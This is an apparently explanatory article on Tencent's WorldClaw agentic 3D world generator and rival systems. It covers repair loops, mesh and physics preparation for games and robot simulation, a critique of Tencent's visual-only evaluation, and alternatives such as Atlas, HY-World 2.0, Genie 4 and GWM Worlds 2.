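| Task | Single attempt | BlenderAlchemy | VIGA |
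|---|---|---|---|
| Move the camera to match the target | 0.58 | 1.75 | 1.44 |
| Edit the scene from a fixed view | 2.75 | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| Explore the scene and edit it in several steps | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.53 |

Both loops beat a single attempt on every task. VIGA's advantage over BlenderAlchemy was largest on the task with several steps, where BlenderAlchemy often overwrote its own earlier edits. But GPT-4o also awarded the scores, and even VIGA's 1.53 is a poor result. Loops can also make results worse. On a separate test of changing an object's shape, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B's average pixel error rose from 7.76 in one attempt to 13.51 with VIGA.

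SceneWeaver, which furnishes rooms, has a loop more like WorldClaw's. After each edit, GPT-4 looks at a labelled view from above and a list of object positions, then scores the room from 0 to 10. The agent tackles the most serious problem next and can return to an earlier version if the room gets much worse. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *SceneWeaver*, removed parts of the system and compared the results on three kitchens:

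| Version | Realism | Function | Layout | Completeness | Colliding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 0 |
| No feedback from the scores | 8.0 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| All steps planned in advance | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | not listed here |
| No physical correction | 8.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

Feedback raised every visual score by at least a point, and a separate physical correction program removed the collisions. However, the sample was only three kitchens. GPT-4 also both guided the repairs and judged the results, so the version with feedback should be expected to score higher.

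InfiniDream uses the same language model as WorldClaw. On 25 animals and plants, its similarity to reference pictures was 0.334 without refinement, 0.438 with three rounds and 0.494 with up to six. These rounds improved the code for single objects, so the result is more relevant to WorldClaw's materials than to its floating huts. The gain was smaller in *Procedura* (2026), which describes a system that models objects from parts. The system's overall score fell from 0.828 to 0.800 without the refinement loop, and to 0.791 without the planning stage.

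More rounds of feedback don't always help. *Code-as-Room* (2026) tested a loop that rebuilds rooms from overhead pictures. The overlap with the correct layout rose from 64.0% without feedback to 66.2% after five rounds, then fell to 64.2% after ten. The accuracy of the objects' rotations also rose and then fell, although the system kept finding a few more of the missing objects. The agent probably overcorrected by continuing to move furniture that was already in a good place.

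Each round also takes time. SceneWeaver needs 8.6 minutes per round and about an hour per room. SceneWeaver reports that most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds, but its bedrooms scored 7 for completeness with a limit of three rounds and 9.4 with the usual limit of ten.

A human reviewer can sometimes replace several rounds of automated repair. *LIVIN* (2026) describes digital copies of real homes. Agents that refined these scenes alone used over 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. A version with human review used just over 70 million and produced more plausible rooms, partly because the reviewer stopped repairs that weren't working.

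## Preparing the world for a game or a robot simulation

After its repairs, WorldClaw outputs the terrain, a separate textured mesh for every object, and a record of each object's position. A game engine can load and display the world, but a player could do little except look around. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks reliable moving parts, interaction, physics and navigation.

Take a timber house in a medieval village, one of the settings Tencent tried. From the street it may look complete, with a door, shuttered windows and a chimney. But the door is just a raised patch of the wall, and there are no rooms behind it, because the image model painted only the outside. (The house's measurements below are invented.)

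### Fewer triangles

A game that shows 60 pictures a second has about 17 milliseconds to draw each one. If a house has 500,000 triangles, a street of 40 such houses has 20 million, and the game may stutter whenever the player looks down the street. A simplification program merges neighbouring points where the surface is nearly flat, so a plain wall ends up with a few large triangles while the window frames keep more. Developers often make several versions of each house and show the coarser ones from a distance.

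Generated meshes also contain holes and badly joined faces, which slow down later steps. *EmbodiedGen V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds indoor worlds for training robots, and reports a test on 200 objects generated with SAM 3D, which also makes WorldClaw's first meshes. Repair and simplification cut the average visible mesh from 51.6 to 1.4 megabytes and the time to prepare an object from 21.3 to 2.6 minutes.

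### Solid walls

A player can walk through a wall unless the engine has a collision shape for it, which is an invisible and usually simpler copy of the wall. Without a collision shape for the terrain, the player falls through the ground. Terrain is easier to handle because many physics engines accept a height field directly.

For objects, engines work best with convex shapes, which have no dents or holes. Formally, a shape $C$ is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it:

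$$(1-t)\,\mathbf{a} + t\,\mathbf{b} \in C \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b} \in C \text{ and } 0 \le t \le 1$$

A single convex shape can fit a crate closely, but around a house with a porch it would also fill the space under the porch roof, and the player would bump into empty air a metre from the door. Convex decomposition solves this by covering the house with several convex pieces, such as a box for each wall and a wedge for the roof.

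EmbodiedGen V2 tested this step with a simulated robot arm that tried to grasp and lift each of its objects from four angles. The arm succeeded 98.6% of the time with decomposed shapes and 96.5% with the full visible mesh as the collision shape. The difference is small, but the full meshes also took up five times as much space.

### Where characters can walk

Computer-controlled villagers need a navigation mesh, which is a map of the ground they can walk on. The engine builds the mesh by finding surfaces that are level enough, with enough space around and above them for a character of a given size, and joining neighbouring patches. In a game that relies on this mesh, villagers without one stand still or walk into walls.

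The map can show problems that are not visible in a render. A doorway 90 centimetres wide may look fine, but a character whose collision shape is a metre across cannot fit through it. In the canyon from the earlier examples, the walls slope at 53 degrees. If characters can only climb slopes of up to 45 degrees, the villages on the ledges are cut off from the river unless somebody adds a path. Meta's WorldGen, a rival system, plans the walkable space before it generates the detailed scene.

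*SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes an agent that builds outdoor scenes in the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and sets navigation tasks in them. The agent picks a start and a goal on the navigation mesh, calculates the shortest route between them, and discards the pair if no route exists. Running the same test from the village square to every front door would identify any houses that can't be reached.

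### Weight and grip

The house can stay fixed, so it doesn't need a mass, but the barrel beside it needs one if players are supposed to knock it over. An engine that used the density of water for every object would give an empty 0.2-cubic-metre barrel a mass of 200 kilograms, and a kick would barely move it.

Friction matters most on slopes. A crate stays put on a slope of angle $\theta$ only if its friction coefficient $\mu$, which measures how well the two surfaces grip, satisfies

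$$\mu \ge \tan\theta$$

A crate on a hillside that rises three metres for every four metres of horizontal distance needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.75 to stay in place. With a coefficient of 0.5, it slides downhill as soon as the simulation starts.

In EmbodiedGen V2, a model that reads images estimates each object's real size, mass and friction from renders. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar step to furnish rooms and whole houses, again with objects made by SAM 3D. Once SceneSmith's agents have placed the objects, a program moves overlapping ones apart, turns on gravity and lets everything settle.

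In 179 rooms, 1.2% of SceneSmith's objects collided and 95.6% were stable. The figures for the best earlier system were 3.0% and 60.8%, though Pfaff and colleagues had to add collision shapes and physical properties to its scenes before they could test them. In whole buildings, which contained 214 objects on average, stability fell to 79.8%, so around 40 objects in a typical building moved.

### A door that opens

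To make the house's door work, an artist has to cut it out of the wall, give it thickness, finish the edges of the opening and add a hinge. If $\mathbf{p}$ is a point on the hinge, opening the door by an angle $\theta$ moves each of its points $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{p} + R(\theta)\,(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{p}), \qquad 0^\circ \le \theta \le 90^\circ$$

where $R(\theta)$ is a rotation around the vertical axis. If the artist leaves $\mathbf{p}$ in the middle of the door, it turns like a revolving door. The collision shape has to move with it, or the player will walk into an invisible door that is still closed. The game also needs a script that opens the door when the player presses a button. A cart needs the same treatment for each wheel; otherwise it slides along with its wheels locked.

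Finding the parts automatically is still unreliable. EmbodiedGen V2 labels which faces of a mesh belong to which part, but the segmentation model's raw output gave usable parts for only 47.0% of 200 objects. Cleaning up boundaries and merging pieces of the same part raised this to 69.5%. The labels also don't include hinges. SceneSmith avoids the problem by taking cabinets and appliances with working doors from a library, because Pfaff and colleagues found that generators don't yet make such objects reliably. A library works well for ordinary kitchens but is less likely to have the right door for a pirate tavern.

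Opening the house's door also reveals that it has no interior. Engines often don't draw the back of a surface, so the player might see through the back wall to the far side of the village. An artist could make the rooms with SceneSmith or EmbodiedGen V2, which generate only indoor scenes, but would have to match the rooms' walls, windows and doorway to a shell that WorldClaw didn't design to contain rooms.

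### Trying it in the engine

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, test the physics during construction. Their system also makes indoor scenes, mostly with rigid objects, and takes any with moving parts from a library. After every change, it loads the room into NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Sim and rejects placements that collide or fall over. A separate visual check looks for missing or misplaced objects. The team built 15 rooms with each combination of checks:

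| Checks used | Objects that collide | Stable objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 80.3% |
| Visual only | 3.7% | 84.1% |
| Physics only | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| Both | 0.8% | 100.0% |

The physics check accounts for nearly all of the gain in stability, so a similar test would probably find faults that WorldClaw's agent misses in its renders. However, the definition of "stable" is fairly loose. An object passes if it moves no more than 20 centimetres and turns no more than eight degrees during a short simulation, so a cup could slide 20 centimetres along a shelf and still pass.

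SimWorld Studio checks collisions and support each time its agent changes an object, and a model that reads images then compares screenshots with the prompt. On nine test scenes, a coding agent without the system's special tools scored 0.16 out of 1 for overall quality. Adding the tools raised the score to 0.45, adding the checks raised it to 0.55, and letting the agent save successful repairs as reusable skills raised it to 0.76. With Claude Opus 4.6, 99% of placements in scenes made from text were free of collisions, but the scenes scored only 0.63 for matching the prompt. Physical validity was evidently easier to achieve than a match with the prompt, partly because SimWorld Studio arranges ready-made buildings from a library. WorldClaw generates new houses, which would need more preparation before use in a game or simulation.

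Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a world is useful. People inspected 150 worlds that EmbodiedGen V2 had built for robot tasks and found 83.3% usable without changes. Most of the others had objects of the wrong size, damaged shapes or poor placements. In 240 trials with real robots, training in EmbodiedGen V2's worlds raised the success rate from 21.7% to 75.0%. This is strong evidence that generated worlds can be good enough for learning to pick up household objects, but much weaker evidence that they would work for outdoor landscapes, where a robot would have to cope with slopes and loose ground.

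Guo and colleagues propose connecting WorldClaw to an engine such as Unreal, which already has tools for navigation, physics and interaction. That would make most of these steps easier to automate, but a door that is part of the wall would still have to be separated from it before Unreal could add a hinge.

### Objects written as programs

Guo and colleagues suggest addressing that problem by having agents write some objects as programs instead of generating fixed meshes. WorldClaw already does this with its procedural materials. A program for the house could build the walls, the opening and the door as separate parts from the start, and a user could then widen the door by changing one number.

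*Articraft* (2026) describes a system that makes single objects this way. A language model writes a Python program that defines the parts, their shapes and the joints between them. The first column below has values from a desk lamp that Articraft made, and the second has the values that the house's door would need.

| Setting | Lamp's lower arm | House door |
|---|---|---|
| Parts joined | Base and lower arm | Frame and door |
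| Type of joint | Hinge | Hinge |
| Axis | Horizontal | Vertical, along one edge |
| Range of movement | About −20 to 66 degrees | 0 to 90 degrees |

Articraft runs the program and reports errors, loose parts and parts that overlap. The model also writes tests for each object, such as one that checks that a drawer stays on its rails as it opens. It then corrects the program and runs it again. The model uses no renders in this process, which keeps the cost low but lets ugly objects pass.

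People rated 10,909 of Articraft's objects and kept 10,018 of them, or 92%. This rate overstates how well Articraft would handle arbitrary requests, because the team had chosen 245 kinds of object that it handled well. A study with 125 students provides a more informative comparison, on 46 standard categories. Objects that GPT-5.5 made without Articraft ranked second to last among six methods, well behind those it made with Articraft. Articraft's programming tools and tests therefore matter a great deal, even for a strong model.

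*SceneCode* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole rooms. The system lists an object's parts, marks the ones that move, and writes a separate Blender program for each part. If a program fails, the model gets the error message and up to three attempts to repair the program. For cabinets and similar furniture, the instructions require shelves, drawer bottoms and inner walls, so there is something to see when the door opens. The system then adds hinges or sliders, masses and collision shapes.

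On the same object requests, SceneCode's meshes averaged about 6,000 faces, compared with 12,000 for SAM 3D, and had no badly joined edges. But three raters found its rooms less realistic than SceneSmith's, by 0.34 points on a five-point scale. When an object's plan keeps failing its checks, SceneCode leaves the object out. It also has no rule to keep doorways clear, and furniture blocked 12.4% of the doors and windows.

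The same comparison put SceneSmith's collision rate at 18.1% and SceneCode's at 11.3%, whereas SceneSmith's own paper reports a rate of 1.2% for SceneSmith. The two papers used different rooms and different ways of detecting collisions, so their figures can't be compared directly.

A program can also be reused. *RFW-A* (2026) describes agents that write one generator for a category of objects, then vary its settings to produce many versions. The system has made 400,000 objects with moving parts in more than 500 categories. In a WorldClaw village, one house generator could replace dozens of separate reconstructions and give every house a working door.

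Code is less suited to irregular shapes, such as a carved dragon above the door, which are hard to describe with boxes and cylinders. Guo and colleagues therefore also suggest using code for the structure and a 3D generator for the detail. For the house, code could build the walls, floors and hinges, and Hunyuan3D could make the dragon.

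## What Tencent's tests show

Tencent's evidence for WorldClaw is almost entirely visual. *Agentic 3D Open-World Generation at Scale* shows eleven worlds that WorldClaw made, and one comparison in which six systems each built a medieval village. The paper has no scores, no user study, and no numbers for failures, running time or cost.

### The eleven worlds

Guo and colleagues give the prompt for each world and show the result from above, region by region, and at walking height. The walking-height views come with renders of object instances, depth and surface normals for the same scene.

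The finished canyon has a continuous river, the easiest of the prompt's requirements to check from above. Vegetation and settlements surround the river, and the ground height varies a lot between them.

The desert battlefield is harder to judge. The user asked for an open environment in the style of the game *PUBG*, suitable for large-scale combat between players. WorldClaw generated open ground and several compounds with buildings, defensive structures and vehicles, all surrounded by layered rock. The pictures match the kind of place requested, but people would have to play the map to find out whether it suits combat. For example, if one compound overlooked every approach, whoever reached it first would probably win.

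The most demanding prompt was for a medieval-style village with snow-capped mountains, plains, water, a desert and animals. WorldClaw spread houses, windmills and animals across all of this terrain, so the layout map evidently worked. Everything in the scene is a fixed mesh, so the animals can't walk.

The other eight worlds are the pirate island, a snowy valley with futuristic buildings, a village on both banks of a frozen river, a desert camp among dragons, an island with Japanese-style towns, a volcanic demon's lair, a gemstone mine and a valley of Hobbit-style villages. The themes vary a lot, but all eleven worlds are open-air landscapes, and most have groups of buildings with open land between them. That suits a system that builds one height field and fills selected regions. None of the worlds includes a dense city or a building interior.

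### What the pictures can establish

Some of Tencent's claims need only a picture, and others would need a different kind of evidence.

| Claim about WorldClaw | Support from the published pictures |
|---|---|
| The terrain is varied and uneven | Strong; the views from above and the depth renders show it |
| Objects are separate | Good for the objects in view, which have different colours |
| Objects rest properly on the ground | Partial; a gap behind a house may not appear |
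| The worlds are large | Weak; there are no areas or object counts |
| A game character can walk through them | None; this needs collision shapes and a navigation test |
| The system works reliably | None; the number of attempts is unknown |
| The layout map and repair loops improve the result | None; there is no version without them |

The claim that a world stays consistent as the viewer moves hardly needs pictures at all, because WorldClaw stores fixed meshes.

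Pictures also miss much of what a world contains. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of worlds that language models write as code, grades both the code and views of the running world. The two grades disagreed on a third of the items, mostly because the code contained something that no view showed. WorldClaw's scenes could have the same problem if, for example, a village's Blender file included a well that was buried underground and so didn't appear in any picture.

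Reliability is the biggest gap. Guo and colleagues don't say how many worlds WorldClaw made before they chose these eleven. Suppose it produces a good world only 30% of the time and the team runs each prompt five times. The chance of at least one good result is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

so a gallery of the best attempts could look excellent even though most attempts failed. Eleven first attempts in a row would be better evidence, but still not much. A system that failed 24% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a run, since $0.76^{11} \approx 0.05$. Even in the best case, then, the gallery can't rule out a failure rate of about one in five.

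### One village from six systems

Guo and colleagues used a medieval-village theme to compare WorldClaw with five other systems: SynCity, which builds scenes in blocks; World Labs' Marble; the city generator MajutsuCity; Meta's WorldGen; and a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They adapted the wording for systems that needed a different form of input, and show four walking views from each village. The table gives their assessments of the other systems.

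| System | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| SynCity | Captures the medieval theme; stores a lasting 3D scene | Coarse or repeated structures; mismatches between neighbouring blocks; no separate objects |
| Marble | Visually rich from a single viewpoint | Few kinds of object besides buildings and plants; distant areas incomplete or distorted; splats visible close up; no separate objects |
| MajutsuCity | Well-arranged buildings; separate objects | Regular ground; looks more like a city than the village requested |
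| WorldGen | A coherent, walkable village with detailed, stable meshes | Mostly flat, uniform ground; little variety between views |
| GPT-5.6 Sol agent | A complete layout with the main elements of the prompt; separate objects | Simple or repeated shapes, basic materials and the look of a rough draft |

Tencent's researchers judge WorldClaw's village to have the most expressive terrain and the richest content, and they list no weakness in it. They consider WorldGen the closest competitor because its meshes can also be used in a game engine. WorldClaw's claimed lead over WorldGen therefore rests mainly on its hills and more varied content.

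### Problems with the comparison

The judges had built one of the six systems and knew which pictures came from it. Their verdicts may still be right. The faults they describe in Marble, for example, are to be expected from splats, and readers can check some of the verdicts against the pictures. But "richer" and "less visually polished" are matters of taste, and people with no stake in the result might rank the villages differently.

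Four views also cover very little of a village. If a fault is visible from a fifth of the places where a viewer could stand, four randomly chosen views will all miss it 41% of the time ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). The report gives no rule for choosing the views, so they may not be random.

Guo and colleagues criticise Marble for covering fewer of the requested elements, but they don't print the reworded prompts it received. If the reworded prompt mentioned the animals only briefly, or not at all, part of the shortfall would come from the prompt.

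Even if the judging was fair, it doesn't show why WorldClaw did better. WorldClaw used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-Image-2 to make its village, while the rivals ran on other models. A better image model could account for much of the difference, however good the layout map is. Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem. In *VibeWorlding* (2026), every method used the same tools, object library and checking program, and three earlier agents ran on the same language model. *SceneAgent* (2026) gave five rival methods a shared object library. Tencent can't replace the models in Marble, a commercial service, but it could have tested its own system with parts removed one at a time.

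The coding agent is the most interesting rival because, like WorldClaw, it uses a general language model to build a world through code. Guo and colleagues say it had structured planning and specialised skills, but they don't list its tools. If it had no 3D generator, it had to make every house from code, which would help explain why its village looked rough. The comparison would then mostly show the value of SAM 3D and Hunyuan3D.

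An agent's results can depend heavily on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and manages its work. *3DCodeVerse* (2026) describes an improved harness. On 100 prompts for single objects, people preferred this harness's results to those from other set-ups, mainly the models' own, in 69% to 89% of comparisons. A weak result for one GPT-5.6 Sol agent is therefore limited evidence about what GPT-5.6 Sol can build.

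Tests of InfiniDream, the outdoor generator from Huang and colleagues, show that a stronger test was feasible, because InfiniDream and the language-model systems it was compared with all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. On 20 scenes, InfiniDream scored 29.64 on CLIP, a measure of how well a picture matches a text, against 28.85 for a plain coding agent. On ImageReward, which estimates how much people would like a picture, InfiniDream scored −0.877 and the agent scored −0.894. Both gaps are small, so a specialised system doesn't necessarily beat a plain agent by much when the two share a model.

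Thirty people also compared InfiniDream's scenes with those of its rivals. They preferred InfiniDream's overall 83.2% of the time, and thought its scenes matched the prompt better 91.0% of the time. These figures combine the results for the different rivals, so we can't tell how close the plain agent came.

### Does the village theme favour WorldClaw?

The medieval village comparison seems to have required more than a village on a flat field, where WorldClaw's height formula would give it little advantage. Guo and colleagues praise WorldClaw's village for its animals and its distinct but connected regions, which fits the prompt with mountains, plains, water and a desert. If the rivals received similar requirements, the test favoured WorldClaw, which begins by drawing a map of terrain types. The test was a particularly poor fit for MajutsuCity, which is designed to build cities.

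A crowded market town on level ground would have been a useful second theme. Its houses would partly hide one another in the composition image, which can make WorldClaw misjudge their size, and WorldClaw would have far more objects to reconstruct. MajutsuCity and WorldGen might well have done better than WorldClaw on this theme.

The choice is reasonable, though, because Tencent presents WorldClaw as a way to make large outdoor worlds, and a village spread over varied terrain is a fair test of that. The pictures make it plausible that WorldClaw handled this kind of landscape better than its five rivals, but they don't support a general ranking of the six systems.

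### Newer rivals

According to the reference list, the team accessed Marble on 17 July 2026, and the report came out three weeks later. Several of the systems already look dated.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agent is now the most outdated of the systems in Tencent's tests. DoNews' November 2026 article *从Vibe Video到Vibe World，Claude、GPT与视频模型争当“造物主”？* describes how GPT-6 Astra operates Blender and Unreal Engine directly to model objects and lay out scenes. It also reports that in the first days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, one creator had it write about 4,800 lines of Python that built and animated a pelican on a bicycle in Blender, including the feathers and chain. Others used it to make playable 3D games.

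These are showpieces that creators chose to publish, so they have the same weakness as Tencent's gallery. Even so, they suggest that a current coding agent probably wouldn't build a village of simple, repeated shapes anymore. WorldClaw could also improve with a newer Claude, and nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches on current models.

SynCity dates from 2025, and newer methods already existed when Tencent ran its test. Guo and colleagues cite systems such as Extend3D, which generates overlapping parts of a scene together. They say this keeps neighbouring regions more consistent than expanding a scene piece by piece. Because they criticise SynCity for inconsistency between regions, Extend3D might have been harder to outperform.

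Tencent's own HY-World 2.0 is also missing from the comparison. Tencent Hunyuan lists a model with about 17 billion parameters that expands a panorama into a world of Gaussian splats. The team could have run HY-World 2.0 on the same theme to show how separate meshes compare with splats.

### The price of depending on other models

Several steps in WorldClaw need strong models, and open-source models often failed at those steps. Guo and colleagues don't name the models they tried or give failure rates, so it is hard to tell how far behind the open-source ones were.

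Failures like these compound because each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a world needs a usable layout map, a working terrain program and an accurate composition image. If each succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed 73% of the time. If each succeeds 60% of the time, all three succeed only 22% of the time. Allowing up to three attempts at each step would raise that 22% to 82%, provided the agent recognised every failure. This would be hard, because a bad layout map can look reasonable.

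Training open models for the job might narrow the gap. *VibeWorlding* trained versions of the open model Qwen3-VL with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters to build worlds with its tools. But those models draw on an existing object library, which is probably easier than writing terrain from scratch and generating every house.

For now, WorldClaw's results depend on services that Tencent doesn't control. If Anthropic or OpenAI changed or withdrew a model, the same canyon prompt might produce a different canyon. Tencent does own Hunyuan3D, which limits the quality of the objects.

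### Time and cost

The server had four NVIDIA H20 graphics processors, but Guo and colleagues do not report how long a world takes to generate or how much it costs. They warn that more objects and more repair rounds increase both.

A rough formula shows how quickly the time can grow. If a world has $n$ objects, each takes $t$ seconds to reconstruct, and each needs $k$ repair rounds of $r$ seconds, the object stage takes about

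$$T = n\,(t + k r)$$

If each of 100 objects takes 10 seconds to reconstruct and goes through two 30-second repair rounds, the total is 7,000 seconds, or just under two hours. Only the 10 seconds is close to a measured figure for SAM 3D; the other numbers are invented. Doubling both the number of objects and the repair rounds per object would raise the total to 26,000 seconds, or more than seven hours. Both totals leave out planning, terrain and image generation.

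Sharing the reconstructions among all four graphics processors would cut them from 1,000 seconds to 250. The whole stage would be only 11% shorter, because the agent would still take 6,000 seconds to repair objects one at a time. Much of the stage would be spent waiting for Claude's replies and Blender's renders.

The bill is structured similarly. The user pays for the server, and also pays Anthropic for every repair round and OpenAI for every image. A world with many small faults could cost far more than one of the same size that came out well the first time. The price of the worst cases might be more useful to a game studio than the average price.

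The user also has to wait for all of this before exploring. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldStream* that systems that build explicit scenes have to generate them before play begins. Their system plans and builds the land ahead of a moving player, and compiling a new tile took 2.1 seconds on average. It uses simpler objects from a library, so it gives up some of WorldClaw's detail for a shorter wait.

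### No independent test so far

No independent trial, replication or later version of WorldClaw was known as of early December 2026. Outsiders could try to rebuild the system from its formulas, but they would have to guess the agents' instructions, the repair thresholds and much else.

Other researchers have cited WorldClaw without testing it, so their papers add no evidence about how well it works. Huang and colleagues cite it but leave it out of InfiniDream's experiments. Ma and colleagues mention this kind of agentic construction as a possible source of richer detail for WorldStream. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldWeave*, summarize WorldClaw in one sentence of their survey of earlier work.

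A public vote would be one way to compare WorldClaw with other systems. On the website *LLM 3D Worlds Arena*, visitors explore two worlds without knowing which system made each, then choose the better one. They control the camera, so they can look behind the houses. The site accepts meshes, so visitors could judge a WorldClaw village even if Tencent kept the code private.

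## Choosing another method of making a world

Tencent hasn't released WorldClaw's code, so anyone who wants to generate a world today has to use another method. The alternatives differ most in what the user receives. Marble, Atlas and HY-World 2.0 produce a stored scene, usually made of splats. Genie and GWM Worlds 2 stream video that responds to the user's controls. WorldGen produces textured meshes, and a coding agent writes a program that draws the world each time it runs. All of them could show a medieval village, but only some would let the user move one of its houses across the street.

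### Scenes stored as splats

World Labs opened Marble to the public in November 2025. Marble makes a world from text, pictures, video or a rough 3D layout. If the user types a single sentence, Marble has to fill in almost everything. For more control, the user can supply one picture for the view ahead and another for the view behind, and Marble generates the space that joins them. According to *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, an article about the release, Marble can export collider meshes, which serve as collision shapes, and high-quality meshes, which have enough detail for editing.

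World Labs announced Marble's successor, Atlas, on 1 September 2026 and opened it to everyone in mid-November. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates one picture at a time and records each picture's camera position. A user might supply a photo of a village square and ask for the view from ten metres to the left. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until it has a picture that fits the photo. The new picture then becomes a reference for the next one.

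Atlas can also generate a depth map for each picture, which is used to turn the flat pictures into a 3D scene. A pixel's place in the picture and its depth determine a point in space, using the same geometry WorldClaw uses to place its huts. Calculating that point for every pixel gives a cloud of points. Pictures from other positions add points for the backs of the houses. Atlas then fills the remaining gaps and turns the cloud into splats.

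The scene can be faithful to a real place only where the input shows it. In one of World Labs' examples, Atlas generated an aerial view from a single photo taken on the ground. The garden in the photo came out correctly, and the model filled in the rest with invented detail. Adding a second photo corrected the cottage next to the garden, and a third corrected the main house. Invented details don't matter for an imaginary village, but somebody copying a real street would need to photograph all of it.

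According to World Labs, Atlas can generate up to a minute of video at 1440p along an exact path set by the user. In 75% to 94% of comparisons with five video models, outside raters judged that Atlas followed the intended camera path better. However, Atlas received the path as numbers while the other models received a written description, so the test partly measured the advantage of numerical input. On seven benchmarks, Atlas's average error in locating surfaces was about 2.5% of the distance, compared with 2.9% for the best specialised open-source model. For a house 40 metres away, either error is roughly a metre.

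The public version comes with four tools. *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (Zhang, 2026), a hands-on review, reports that Viewfinder turns up to 64 inputs into a scene, which can be saved as a video or as splats in PLY or SPZ format. Relight changes the lighting. Splat to mesh converts a scene to a textured mesh in GLB, a format that game engines can load. This conversion changes how the surface is stored but may not separate the objects in the scene, so the blacksmith's house may still be joined to the street.

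Chisel, the fourth tool, comes closest to WorldClaw. Zhang gave it a childlike drawing of a house, a tree and a winding path. An agent made a reference picture, built the scene from plain white shapes, added doors and signs, and fixed shapes that floated or cut into each other. Atlas then painted the detail over this model. A user can therefore move a building while it is still a white block and have Atlas render the scene again, but can't edit the finished splats as freely.

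When Zhang tried the service, a full splat scene cost 5,000 credits and new users received 10,000. The dollar price is less clear. Foroudian (2026), in *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, found no complete official price list and treated reports of $5 per scene as unverified.

### Running a generator at home

Tencent's HY-World 2.0 also makes splats or meshes, and anyone with enough hardware can run it without paying for each scene. Tencent Hunyuan divides the work into four stages, each with its own component:

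1. HY-Pano 2.0 generates a panorama, a picture that covers every direction from one point in the village.
2. WorldNav plans paths for a camera to follow from that point, avoiding obstacles.
3. WorldStereo 2.0 generates new pictures along those paths, using the earlier ones to keep the houses consistent.
4. WorldMirror 2.0 estimates the depth and camera position of each picture, and a program fits splats to the results.

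The camera paths matter because a panorama shows nothing behind the nearest row of houses. Moving the camera around the houses lets the generator fill in the next street, although it has to make up what is there.

Tencent's own tests show that a single picture leaves much of a scene undetermined. WorldStereo 2.0 scored 41.4 out of 100 for reconstructing surfaces from single photographs of real places in the Tanks and Temples collection, ahead of the best rival at 36.7. The score combines how much of the generated surface is in the right place with how much of the real surface it covers. A low score matters little for a fantasy village, which has no correct version to compare with.

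The hardware is the bigger obstacle. The main panorama model has about 80 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they need about 160 gigabytes of memory, far more than a consumer graphics card has. Tencent also lists a variant with about 425 million parameters, but its name suggests it is an add-on to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which would also need memory. Someone who already has a panorama can skip this stage and begin with WorldNav.

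Tencent Hunyuan presents HY-World 2.0 as better than video models in nearly every way, with unlimited playing time, exact control and "fully editable" results. The first two claims are fair, because a graphics card can keep drawing a stored scene from any position. The third is overstated, because a user can delete splats or reshape a mesh but still has to find the edges of the blacksmith's house by hand.

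### Video that responds to the player

An interactive video model stores no village at all. It generates the next frame from the frames so far and the user's latest action:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, such as turning left, and $p$ gives the probability of each possible next frame. At 24 frames a second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame.

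Google DeepMind's Genie 3 made this approach widely known. It generates worlds at 720p and 24 frames a second that stay consistent for minutes, according to *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk about the model. The user can type an event, such as a sudden storm, and the model adds it to the next frames. Google's *Project Genie* introduced a web app where the public could try the model. Sessions ended after 60 seconds, according to Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford and the University of Southern California, though users could return to their world afterwards.

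Consistency is hard because the house behind the player exists only in earlier frames. A minute of play takes 1,440 frames. If each frame had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the colour of the blacksmith's door, the door would keep its colour for the whole minute only 24% of the time ($0.999^{1440} \approx 0.24$). A stored scene doesn't have this problem because the door is generated only once.

The newest version, Genie 4, was announced on 27 October with sound, better physics and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). It opened to eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Users can describe changes while they play, such as new characters or different weather (Google DeepMind, *Genie 4*). Google's Gemini models help keep the world coherent as it changes.

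These live changes are a kind of editing, but they differ from moving an object in Blender. If the player asks for a taller blacksmith's house, the next frames may well show one, but there is no 3D model whose height somebody could set to nine metres, and no file to open in another program. TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models with new Marble* (2025) made the same point about Genie 3, which produces no 3D asset to export.

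Runway, known for its video generators, released GWM Worlds 2 as a research preview in September. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) lists the same resolution and frame rate as Genie 3, with sound and no preset limit on session length. The houses in a village could still change during an hour-long session, since a model can keep generating frames without keeping the world consistent.

Runway separates the lasting features of a world from its events. The lasting features are set by a first frame and a description of the scene, its characters and its "laws", such as normal gravity or a camera that follows one person. The events go on a timeline. For example, a blacksmith might hammer a horseshoe from the fourth to the seventh second, while rain starts at the sixth. The model has learned to follow the written laws, but no physics engine enforces them, so a wall described as solid will probably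 stop the player but might not.

Runway began with a model that generates all the frames of a clip together, so early frames can depend on later ones. This works for a finished film, but in a game the later frames depend on keys the player hasn't pressed yet. Runway therefore retrained the model to generate frames in order and fast enough to respond to a player live.

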